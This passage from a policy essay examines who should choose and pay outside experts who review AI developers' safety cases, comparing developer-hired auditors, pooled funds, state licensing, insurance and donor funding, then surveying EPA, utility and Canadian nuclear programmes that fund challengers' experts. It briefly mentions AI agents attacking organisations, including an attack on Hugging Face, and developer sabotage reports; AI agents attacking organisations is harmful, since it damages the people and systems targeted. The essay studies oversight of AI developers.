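The hospital would have few rights after that. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a developer, the developer can see the file, and its outside technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents under strict confidentiality terms. The rules give no similar right to affected parties or civil society groups. Even if the hospital had supplied the evidence that started the case, it could be unable to send an expert to read the developer's reply.

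National regulators are better placed because a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in one country, can ask for help from the panel. The Office has two weeks to decide, and if it agrees, the Commission appoints three panel members. This help could matter a great deal to smaller countries. In the same issue of the Future of Life Institute newsletter, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, says that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing technical staff to companies that pay more.

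### Would it be better to employ the experts?

The UK has set up AISI, and the US has set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to build this expertise inside government.

In-house experts remember what a developer claimed about its last model, and they can tell whether a contractor's report is any good. They may also notice a problem that nobody thought to hire a contractor to look for. But the government has to compete for them with companies that pay far more.

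These institutes buy expertise too. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice on the UK government's procurement site, Find a Tender, records a contract for outside help that AISI signed in July 2025. According to another notice on the site, AISI held no competition for a review of its risk assessment methods because only one supplier could provide the service. That may have been true, but a regulator with one possible supplier has little choice if that supplier turns out to have a conflict of interest. CAISI also bought biological tests from SecureBio, which is now a contractor for the AI Office.

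Expertise doesn't guarantee access either, as AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 shows. The AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to demand access but not enough money to examine every model closely. A regulator needs both access and the resources to use it, as well as at least a few permanent staff who can read a safety case well enough to know which outside expert to call.

### What if everyone hires the same experts?

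SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI in 2026, has had a contract with the US government, and is writing biological tests for the AI Office. A campaign group worried about AI and pandemics might well want to hire it too. SaferAI, another partner in Lot 1, took part in the outside review of DeepMind's safety case.

An evaluator that works for several developers sees their systems and learns what good evidence looks like. But its future access often depends on the company it is judging, a pressure that METR has acknowledged.

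The tender notice contains no rules on conflicts of interest, though the full specifications for bidders may. The closest published rules are those for independent experts in the European Commission's 2026 regulation. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment, and the Commission can dismiss them if their circumstances change.

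These rules require the Commission to consider past contracts, but they don't say that a recent contract disqualifies an expert. SecureBio's work on Astra would therefore count against appointing it to evaluate an OpenAI model this year, but wouldn't necessarily rule it out. This flexibility is probably right while there are so few experts, because a strict ban could leave the Commission with people who have never tested a frontier model.

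The regulation gives only the developer the right to send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert's appointment. This is a weakness, because a developer has good reason to object to an expert who works for a competitor but no reason to object to one who is too friendly to it. The regulation also does not expressly require the Commission to publish these experts' declarations, although it must publish those of panel members, so a civil society group might not know of any grounds for objection.

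Publishing the declarations would be an easy improvement. The Commission could also have different organisations write and run the tests, so that SecureBio writes a biological test and an organisation with no recent OpenAI contract runs it on OpenAI's model. California's plan for state-assigned auditors is another way to stop developers from choosing who judges them.

None of this would create more experts, and confidentiality makes the shortage worse for other challengers. Someone who has read a developer's secrets for the Commission can't use them when advising a hospital, and may have to refuse the hospital's work to avoid using them by accident. But the Commission must keep a reserve list of qualified applicants whom it did not appoint to the scientific panel, and with their permission it could give challengers their names.

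## Who should choose and pay the experts who examine AI developers?

The European Commission can appoint its own experts to examine an AI model, but most outsiders who examined developers in 2026 needed the developer's permission, and they have to consider whether it will let them in again. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

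A developer that also pays its evaluator could cut off the evaluator's income as well as its access. There are five main options for choosing and paying evaluators. The simplest leaves this problem in place by letting the developer hire its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund that picks the assessors. California plans to license auditors and may eventually assign them. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers assess the risk with their own money at stake. The fifth option is donor funding, which already supports nonprofits such as METR.

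| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the expert has reason to do | Who has adopted or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an auditor | Developer | Developer | Keep the client | Illinois legislature (SB 315); White House accord |
| Common fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Satisfy whoever runs the fund | Koivula and Tlaie; Anthropic supports pooled funding |
| State licenses auditors | Developer, from a licensed list, or the state | Developer | Keep the licence, and the client if the developer chooses | California (SB 813, AB 1405 and the November 2026 report); the FRONTIER Act in Congress |
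| Insurer assesses the risk | Developer chooses the insurer | Developer, through premiums | Avoid paying claims | AI Frontiers |
| Donors pay | Donors choose whom to fund; developer grants access | Donors | Keep the donors and the access | METR, Transluce |

### What if the developer hires its own auditor?

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which is summarised in *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law.

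The auditor may see anything it reasonably needs. Its report must describe material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, but the public gets only a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by the start of July the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

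The White House accord of 29 September is much looser. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that dismissed an awkward auditor would risk bad publicity but no legal penalty.

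The Illinois audit is mostly an audit in the narrow sense, so a developer could pass it with a safety case that doesn't support its conclusion.

Letting developers hire auditors has practical advantages, because developers have the money and can hire a specialist without waiting for a government tender. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine cases from high-risk industries. They describe auditors chosen by the audited company as flexible but "lenient for re-selection", whereas an auditor chosen by a public body has to do good work to be chosen again. These are idealised types taken from earlier research, and the paper warns that, in practice, publicly appointed auditors often have conflicts of interest too.

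Defenders of the arrangement can reply that an auditor's reputation is its main asset, because no developer would pay for approval from an auditor known to approve anything. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, had an international reputation to lose, but Koivula and Tlaie recount that it also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

### Does it matter who pays?

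Enron is one case, and people remember it because it was extreme. Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing shows such incentives "systematically bias findings toward management-friendly outcomes", but the evidence from company accounts is more mixed.

Almost every listed company pays its own auditor, so researchers have hardly any audits paid for by someone else to use as a comparison. Instead, they study whether auditors are more lenient with clients that pay them more. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) looked at companies in financial distress and found no significant link between consulting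 fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might not survive.

Laboratory evidence suggests that auditors can be biased without being dishonest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, asked people to value a company, with some acting as auditor for the buyer or the seller. Those acting as auditors gave valuations that favoured their own client, even when they reported privately and had a reason to be accurate. If AI evaluators are similar, requiring them to disclose their fees will warn readers but won't correct the evaluators' bias.

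Bond ratings provide a cleaner comparison because one agency changed who paid it. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had been the stricter of the two, but after the change its ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise was in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those expected to bring in higher fees.

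The best evidence I would put in front of a legislator comes from factory pollution.

 

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also rewarded auditors for accuracy.

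Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Auditors under the new one were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a safety case, because a second team can measure the same chimney but can only judge whether an argument supports its conclusion.

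AI evaluators may be more dependent on their clients than accountants are, because there are so few frontier developers. If all clients pay the same fee, an accounting firm with 500 clients loses 0.2% of its income when one leaves, while an evaluator with five clients loses 20%.

### Can rules keep a paid auditor honest?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to do much of the work, and they propose safeguards for the auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies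 they audit.

The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking each developer to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety employees. A developer would find it harder to pressure three groups than one, because any of them could publish what the others left out.

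An auditor can be independent and still be able to check very little. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an auditor could check. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper treats level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. The paper says that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

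A challenger should ask how much access an auditor had, as well as who paid for the audit. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, it could not verify many of the company's answers, and a different source of funding would not have changed that. An auditor paid by the developer but with access to its training records may know more than a fully independent auditor who has to take the developer's word.

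Several contributors to the paper work for organisations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, that would get more work under its proposals. That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how much auditing the paper recommends, though the safeguards it proposes would also constrain those organisations.

### Would a common fund solve the problem?

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. They compare these sums with the audit fees of large American companies. Even $9.5 million is well over twice the yearly average of the AI Office's technical assistance contracts, which have to cover every developer.

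The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a developer could not dismiss one for a harsh report. Assessors would rotate after a set period. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications and approve methods.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, set up the fund by bringing together the fund's founding members and providing the initial money. That would give the developers a strong say in the original rules, including who counts as a qualified assessor and which methods are acceptable. An assessor that offends one developer today can still work for the others. If the fund became the main buyer of assessments, an assessor could lose nearly all its work at once if the fund's board turned against it.

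An independent administrator would help, as when the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, originally ran the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund. But the administrator would still need contributions the next year, and a voluntary fund can't stop its largest contributor from leaving. Making the payments compulsory and giving the industry a minority of the board seats could address this. The fund would probably be better for being more like a tax than an industry initiative.

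Calculating the contribution would cause arguments too, because a company can use the same data centre to train new models and to answer customers' questions. If the company spending $100 billion decided that only 40% of it counted as general-purpose AI development, its contribution would fall from $50 million to $20 million. A levy on total revenue would be cruder but harder for companies to reduce.

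The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. This would avoid having an industry body write the rules. But developers would fund the clearinghouse through voluntary fees, so the company most in need of an audit could stay out.

Anthropic has also supported pooling. In June 2026 it proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish almost anything they wanted, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review. Those terms are better than METR's a month earlier, when its agreement with Anthropic included a veto.

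### Should the state choose the auditor?

California has started by addressing who is qualified. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as able to assess AI systems. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the state's deadline for certifying these organisations, though Newsom has since told agencies to move faster.

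The June version of SB 813 distinguished a minimum standard, which would test whether a system complied with state law, from an advanced one, which would test whether it went substantially further, including whether the remaining risk was appropriate given how likely and severe the harm might be. An assessment against the advanced standard would come much closer to reviewing a safety case. Under the bill, an auditor could also have its registration suspended or ended if a conflict of interest impaired its independence.

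A licence can keep out incompetent auditors and punish the worst conduct. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing the gentlest auditor on the list. AI Frontiers makes this objection to the whole family of licensing plans, in which developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Supporters expect competition to improve the verifiers' standards, but the verifiers would be competing for the developers' business. (The essay says that SB 813 failed. It describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and Newsom signed the bill after further changes.)

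According to AI Frontiers, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, has the same weakness. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes the bill as embedding outside evaluators in the companies and says OpenAI supports it.

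An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required developers to retain a licensed organisation twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records. A federal centre would have set rules on conflicts of interest and could have referred problems to the attorney general.

A report that California released on 18 November goes further than the state's two laws. Governor Newsom had requested it after AI agents attacked several organisations, and a state agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts. The report recommends mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The licensed organisations that do the testing would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News'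 *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

CalMatters reports that the state could also revoke an auditor's licence for a lack of independence or expertise. The report asks California to consider having officials assign evaluations, so that developers no longer choose who evaluates them. This part most resembles the Gujarat experiment, but it is also one of the more tentative parts.

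The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud meant to widen access to computing power. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, a $2 million audit would raise $100,000, but none of that would necessarily pay for auditing or for a challenger's expert. The surcharge would also add more to the price of a thorough audit than a quick one. This would slightly discourage thorough audits, although it would matter little if the state fixed the scope of each audit. CalCompute could still help outside researchers by giving them computing time to run their own tests.

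A state may not have the expertise to assign auditors well. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-member commission in the June bill could not have the expertise to oversee standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. There is also a political risk that officials will assign friendly auditors. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

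The best reply is that choosing an auditor is much easier than being one. A state could pick at random from the licensed organisations that have no recent contract with the developer, which takes little technical knowledge and leaves little room for favouritism. This requires enough eligible organisations. If a state had licensed five and three had recently worked for the developer, only two would be left to draw from.

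Even with a well-chosen auditor, a developer may do only what the law requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that compulsory assessments can make it harder to win support inside a company for deeper changes. His colleague Miranda Bogen points out that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. But California's report proposes a power to order emergency shutdowns, which would let a regulator act on a very alarming finding.

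None of these recommendations is law. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin notes that the legislature returns on 7 December and says the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. In the statement CalMatters quotes, Becerra mentions incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the assignment of auditors.

### Would insurers be stricter?

AI Frontiers proposes making developers carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misses a danger has to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor may lose its reputation. An insurer would have to estimate the risk to set a premium, and could demand better safeguards before offering cover. It would also have a reason to hire experts who find problems, since going easy on developers to win their business would eventually lead to claims it had to pay.

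This works best for accidents that are frequent enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to cover. Koivula and Tlaie, who also want insurers to reward good assessments, concede that this is difficult for some AI risks because they are global and systemic. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A new safeguard that cut that chance to one in 10,000 would save the public an expected $90 million a year, but the insurer only $900,000. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

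Lawmakers could require far more insurance cover, or make developers share the largest losses, as American nuclear operators do through a common pool on top of their private insurance. But insurers may not want the business. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments to settle whether they can exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that at least some would like to avoid them. Insurance also depends on liability, because the insurer won't have to pay for an injury if the injured person can't win a lawsuit against the developer.

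An affected party should be especially careful about relying on the insurer's assessment. Before an accident, the insurer and the hospital in the pathogen example both want the developer to be cautious. But after an accident, the hospital may want compensation, and the insurer would save money by showing that the developer was not to blame. Experts who had criticised the developer's safeguards in private could then help the insurer defend them.

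### Can donors pay for independent experts?

METR relies on donations and, like Transluce, does not take payment from OpenAI for its evaluations. Charitable funding removes the most obvious financial pressure to please developers and doesn't need a new law. Donors can also pay for work that no developer would commission, such as a review of a safety case that the developer doesn't want revisited.

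An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the developer it examines. Stan reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used a model from the same family as the agents they were investigating. There was so much evidence that they may have had no practical alternative. But OpenAI had supplied the evidence, the model that analysed much of it, and the credits to run that model. A donor could have paid for the credits, but METR would still have relied on OpenAI for the evidence and the model.

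Koivula and Tlaie object to philanthropy mainly because it is unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of assessors. Donors can change their minds after a bad year or when their interests shift. Their views can also affect what gets examined. A foundation worried about human extinction may pay for tests of whether models scheme and show less interest in a hospital's problem. Having several donors makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, and publishing their names and contributions lets readers judge what influence remains. Donations are still a poor way to fund reviews if a regulator needs one for every major release.

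### None of these experts works for the challenger

All five arrangements supply someone to examine the developer, but none gives the hospital its own expert. The hospital could not tell the Illinois auditor what to ask, and under the bill it would see only the published summary. A state-assigned verifier in California would report to the state. The common fund's assessor would answer to the fund, and the insurer's expert to the insurer. METR can choose its own questions when a developer gives it enough freedom, but it doesn't represent the people a model might harm.

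A good independent reviewer would still help the hospital, perhaps more than a weak expert of its own would. The reviewer might raise the objection the hospital cares about. But if the reviewer examined cyberattacks but not laboratory work, the hospital would need someone to read what is available, explain what is missing and press for an answer before the release.

Some of the same money could pay for that person. If the common fund set aside a tenth of a $50 million contribution, it would have $5 million a year for affected parties and civil society groups to hire experts. California could spend its surcharge the same way. Neither plan includes this, so donors are the most likely source of money. A foundation could hire a biologist for the hospital now, but the biologist would probably have to start with what the developer had already published.

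## How have other fields paid for challengers' experts, and did it change anything?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives local groups money to hire someone who can explain technical reports on nearby hazardous waste sites and help them respond. Groups can apply if they live near a site covered by Superfund, the EPA's programme for cleaning up the worst such sites in the country. A hospital that wants its own expert on an AI safety case has to look for a donor instead.

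Some utility and nuclear regulators have similar programmes, a few of them more than forty years old. Their records show fairly clearly which rules keep challengers away, but much less clearly how often a funded expert changed a decision.

### An adviser for people near a Superfund site

Under EPA's *Grants for Technical Assistance* (2000), the first group to win a grant at a site can receive up to $50,000. The group hires its own adviser, who can interpret test results, visit the site and help the group comment on the proposed cleanup.

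Applicants must be people the pollution may affect, and they normally have to form a nonprofit corporation to take part in decisions about the site. Towns, universities and groups affiliated with a national organisation can't apply. A company that may have to pay for the cleanup can't apply either, and a group can't if it takes "money or services" from such a company.

Only one group can hold a grant at each site at a time. When a group writes to say that it wants the money, EPA puts a notice in the local newspaper. Other groups then have 30 days to join the first one or send their own letter, and everyone has another 30 days to apply. This avoids paying several toxicologists to read the same report. But neighbours who disagree about the cleanup, for example because some want it finished quickly and others want all the waste removed, have to share an adviser or compete for one.

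The group must contribute 20% of the project's total cost. If EPA grants the full $50,000, the project costs $62,500 and the group's share is $12,500. Most groups cover their share with volunteer hours, according to EPA's *Superfund Technical Assistance for Communities*. EPA can waive the contribution for a group in financial hardship if the agency hasn't yet made its final cleanup decisions for the site.

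EPA pays most of the money only after the group has incurred the cost. A new group can get up to $5,000 in advance for things like postage and office rent, but it can't spend it on the adviser. The $50,000 limit is worth less than it used to be, because American consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000. EPA can raise the limit for a complicated site, such as one where the cleanup will probably take more than eight years.

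The rule bars groups from spending the money on lawsuits, lawyers' fees for legal action, or the adviser's time as an expert witness. They also can't spend it on challenging EPA's final decisions or collecting new data, such as by drilling a well or testing residents' blood. An adviser who suspects that the company sampled the wrong part of the site can say so (in safety-case terms, identify a defeater), but can't use the grant to take the samples that might confirm it.

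EPA offers two other kinds of help. One is a technical assistance plan, in which the companies responsible for the pollution pay for the community's adviser under a settlement with EPA. EPA oversees the plan, which is available only if the settlement includes it.

The other kind of help comes from a contractor that EPA pays. EPA's *Technical Assistance Services for Communities (TASC) Program* explains that the contractor picks the scientists after consulting both EPA and the community. The scientists cost the community nothing and spare it the paperwork, but they may not advocate for "a particular constituency, position or outcome". They should suit a community that wants a neutral explanation. If a community already thinks EPA is wrong, it needs an expert who can argue its side, which the grant comes closer to paying for.

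EPA counts 292 projects under this contract and its predecessors since 2008, 183 of which supported Superfund communities. The figures don't show whether cleanups improved. Even a count of changed decisions would miss part of the benefit, because some residents will have learned from an adviser that the cleanup plan was sound and they could stop worrying.

### Paying people to argue about electricity bills

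American states have commissions that decide how much electricity and gas companies can charge. A company that wants to raise its prices has to present evidence, and outsiders can join the case as intervenors and bring their own witnesses. The company can usually recover the cost of its lawyers and experts through its prices, so customers pay for the company's side of the case. Intervenor compensation gives customers some money to argue against the increase.

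Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026) found active programmes in thirteen states. They wrote their report, *Powering Participation*, for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, and Gridworks, an electricity grid organisation. They drew on documents, case studies, and interviews and surveys of more than 64 advocates and regulators, nearly all of whom supported the programmes.

That support is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of these people run the programmes or receive money from them, and some had approached the researchers themselves. The Environmental Defense Fund also helps communities to testify in utility cases. Nobody compared similar cases with and without funded intervenors. The report is most convincing on what goes wrong, since its sources had little reason to exaggerate the faults of programmes they liked.

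California shows what can go wrong when groups are paid only after a case is decided. A group must give notice early in the case that it will ask for payment, then pay its own lawyers and experts until the case ends, which may take years. It has 60 days after the decision to file a claim, and an administrative law judge assesses whether it made a "substantial contribution" and what its time was worth.

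The commission is supposed to settle each claim within 75 days, but state auditors found that it did so for only 6% of claims between 2008 and 2012. One organisation that often takes part told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits an average of about 30 months from the start of a case to payment. Some groups borrow at 9% or 10% while they wait. A group that borrowed $100,000 at 10% on the first day and repaid it 30 months later would owe about $25,000 in interest. Most would borrow gradually and owe less, but a group could still lose money on a case even if the judge accepted every hour it claimed.

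Even so, California has the largest programme in the country, and the same auditors concluded that it was largely achieving its purpose. It doesn't cap what a group can claim, and the auditors found that some organisations got at least 90% of their revenue from it. Those organisations can employ people who know the subject well and remember what a company promised last time, but a newcomer without savings can hardly get started.

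When a rule pays challengers for influencing a decision, they can go unpaid if the case ends without one. In 2011 AT&T wanted to buy T-Mobile, and consumer groups argued against the deal before the California commission. AT&T withdrew before the commission ruled on the deal, apparently mainly because federal regulators opposed it. The commission paid the groups anyway, and AT&T went to court. In 2016 the court held that groups can be owed money when a case ends early, but only for work that contributed to an order or ruling the commission made.

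Challengers to AI safety cases would often run into this problem. A developer may best respond to a good counter-case by fixing the safety case or postponing the release, and then no regulator has to rule. A fund with California's rule might therefore refuse to pay for the most successful work it had supported.

Illinois was even stricter. Until a new law took effect in June 2026, its commission could pay a group only if the commission had adopted one of the group's recommendations on a significant issue. This gave groups a reason to argue for whatever the commission would probably accept anyway. The fund for these payments awarded $468,730 in 2025 and still held more than $6 million at the end of the year. Under the new law, a group can qualify unless the commission finds its participation "immaterial", and some groups can get part of the money early.

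The old Illinois rule would be particularly bad for safety cases. Somebody has to be willing to spend a month on an unlikely defeater that would be very serious if true, but experts who get paid only when they win will look for safer objections, such as undefined terms.

Based on the table of programmes in *Powering Participation*, seven of the thirteen states now decide on awards before a case ends, but most of those seven still pay costs only after a group has incurred them. Massachusetts, whose programme opened in July 2026, can pay up to 20% in advance to a group in serious financial difficulty. Offering money earlier doesn't guarantee applicants. Nobody applied in Maine while the state paid only at the end of a case. Maine launched a new programme in 2024 that awards money at the start, and by May 2026 only one group had applied.

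### Who hands out the money?

In Wisconsin, the commissioners themselves decide who gets paid. Advocates there told Westbrook and colleagues that environmental groups' chances of being counted as representing the public interest had depended on the commissioners' politics.

Indiana has tried to keep politics out of its fund, which began with $3 million from a settlement over an abandoned nuclear power plant and spends roughly what its investments earn. A committee of five makes the awards, and its departing members or the organisations that signed the settlement choose replacements. Politicians can't easily interfere with the fund, but it publishes no list of awards, and regular applicants don't know who else has received money or how much. An AI developer could set up a similar trust as part of a legal settlement, but I would want the rules for awards and appointments to be public from the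 start.

Michigan has a better compromise. The governor appoints a board of five, whose members may not have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to a group that is applying for a grant. Utilities supply up to $2.1 million a year for the board's grants and about $1.9 million more for the state attorney general, who also argues for consumers. A group can collect up to 85% of its grant as it spends the money, and gets the rest once the board approves its final report.

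New York takes the money from the company whose project is under review. *The Fund for Municipal and Local Parties*, a guide to the state's older fund, describes the fees for companies that wanted to build large power plants. A company paid $350 per megawatt at the planning stage, up to $200,000, and another $1,000 per megawatt with its application, up to $400,000. For a 100-megawatt plant, this came to $135,000.

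The official in charge of the case reserved at least half of the money for local governments and could award the rest to residents. Applicants had to explain how their expert would add to the evidence and say whether they had tried to get the company to do any study they proposed. They couldn't spend the money on court appeals. The state paid only after the work was done, and any money left over went back to the company.

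The advantage of this approach is that the company pays into the fund before the dispute starts, and pays more for a bigger project. Returning unspent money to the company seems a mistake, because it gives the company a reason to oppose every request. New York still charges developers of large renewable energy and transmission projects for an account of this kind, which Westbrook and colleagues describe as paying for local agencies to take part.

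### Did Michigan's experts save customers $124 million?

Unlike most of the other programmes, Michigan's board tries to measure what its grants achieve. The savings it estimates are impressive, but the estimates also show how hard it is to divide the credit for them.

In one case the gas company Consumers Energy asked for $136 million more in revenue and settled for $35 million, a difference of $101 million. The Citizens Utility Board of Michigan, a consumer group, used a $73,700 grant on the case. The state board credited the group with savings of $5,941,176, which is one seventeenth of $101 million to the dollar, so it apparently split the credit equally among seventeen parties. This is more modest than crediting the group with the whole amount, but it doesn't measure what each party contributed.

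The board seems to have used a different method for an electricity case, where it listed the same $124 million in savings for both the Citizens Utility Board and the Michigan Environmental Council. Adding up the column may therefore count the money twice.

DTE Electric asked to raise household prices by 13.9% and got 6.38%. Funded experts may have caused some of the reduction, but part of it would probably have happened without them. Other people, including the attorney general, were also arguing for lower prices, and a company that expects the commission to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

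The grants could still be an excellent use of money. If the Citizens Utility Board's work caused just 1% of the reduction in the gas case, it saved customers about $1 million, or nearly fourteen times the grant. A similar argument probably holds for AI, since a review costs very little compared with the harm it might prevent. But the benefit is harder to estimate there, because nobody can look up how many disasters a better safety case prevented, whereas Michigan's board can at least start from the size of a bill.

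### Canada's nuclear hearings

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) has paid people to take part in its decisions since 2011, whereas challengers in American nuclear licensing hearings can't count on such funding. CNSC's *Participant Funding Program Guide* lists individuals, Indigenous groups and nonprofits as eligible if they live near the site, hold rights or traditional knowledge that the project concerns, or have "value-added information" about it. Experts who live far from the site can qualify under the last criterion.

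The commission sets a separate budget for each decision. In November 2026 CNSC's *Participant Funding Program* was offering up to C$300,000 for the licence renewal at Chalk River Laboratories, a large research site, and up to C$30,000 for a much smaller application from McMaster University. The commission appoints a committee of at least three outside experts to recommend how to divide the money, then makes the decision itself.

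Successful applicants choose their own professionals and can spend the money on fees, travel and legal advice, but not on a lawyer to represent them. They get paid after they have done the work and sent in a final financial report, so the programme shares California's main weakness, though it promises payment within 30 days of a valid report. One person from each nonprofit must also take personal legal responsibility for the agreement, which might deter small volunteer groups.

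The individual awards are small. The commission offered up to C$150,000 for the 2026 hearing on a nuclear fuel plant in Port Hope, Ontario. It approved C$90,780.72 for six groups, or about C$15,000 each, according to its *Participant funding for Cameco’s application to renew its licence*. That might pay for three or four weeks of a specialist's time, enough to read the company's main documents and write a decent critique but not to do much original analysis.

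Canada also funds scrutiny between licensing decisions. CNSC's *Participant funding for regulatory oversight reports for the 2024 calendar year* (2025) records C$494,467.11 in funding for groups to review the regulator's reports on how the industry performed, including C$20,000 for the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility and C$36,032.72 for the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation. AI challengers could use similar funding after a release, when people start using a model in ways its safety case did not cover.

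A funded group can submit a written report and present it at the hearing. CNSC's *The Participant Funding Program* says the commissioners can then question the group, the company and their own staff about it. An objection therefore has a good chance of getting a public answer, which is useful even if the licence stays the same. To learn how often funded objections changed a licence, someone would have to trace each one to the commission's written reasons. The commission's feedback from participants can't show this, because it is about how to improve the programme.

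The same article calls the commission the only nuclear regulator in the world with such a programme. That may be true of the programme's exact design, but Sweden's radiation regulator gave money to environmental groups for years.

### Sweden's argument about copper

A company that wants to bury nuclear waste has to produce a safety case in the original sense of the term, and it faces some of the same difficulties as an AI developer. It must argue that the waste will stay isolated for about 100,000 years, which it can't test directly. So it combines shorter experiments with models and expert judgement, and a challenger can ask whether these support the conclusion.

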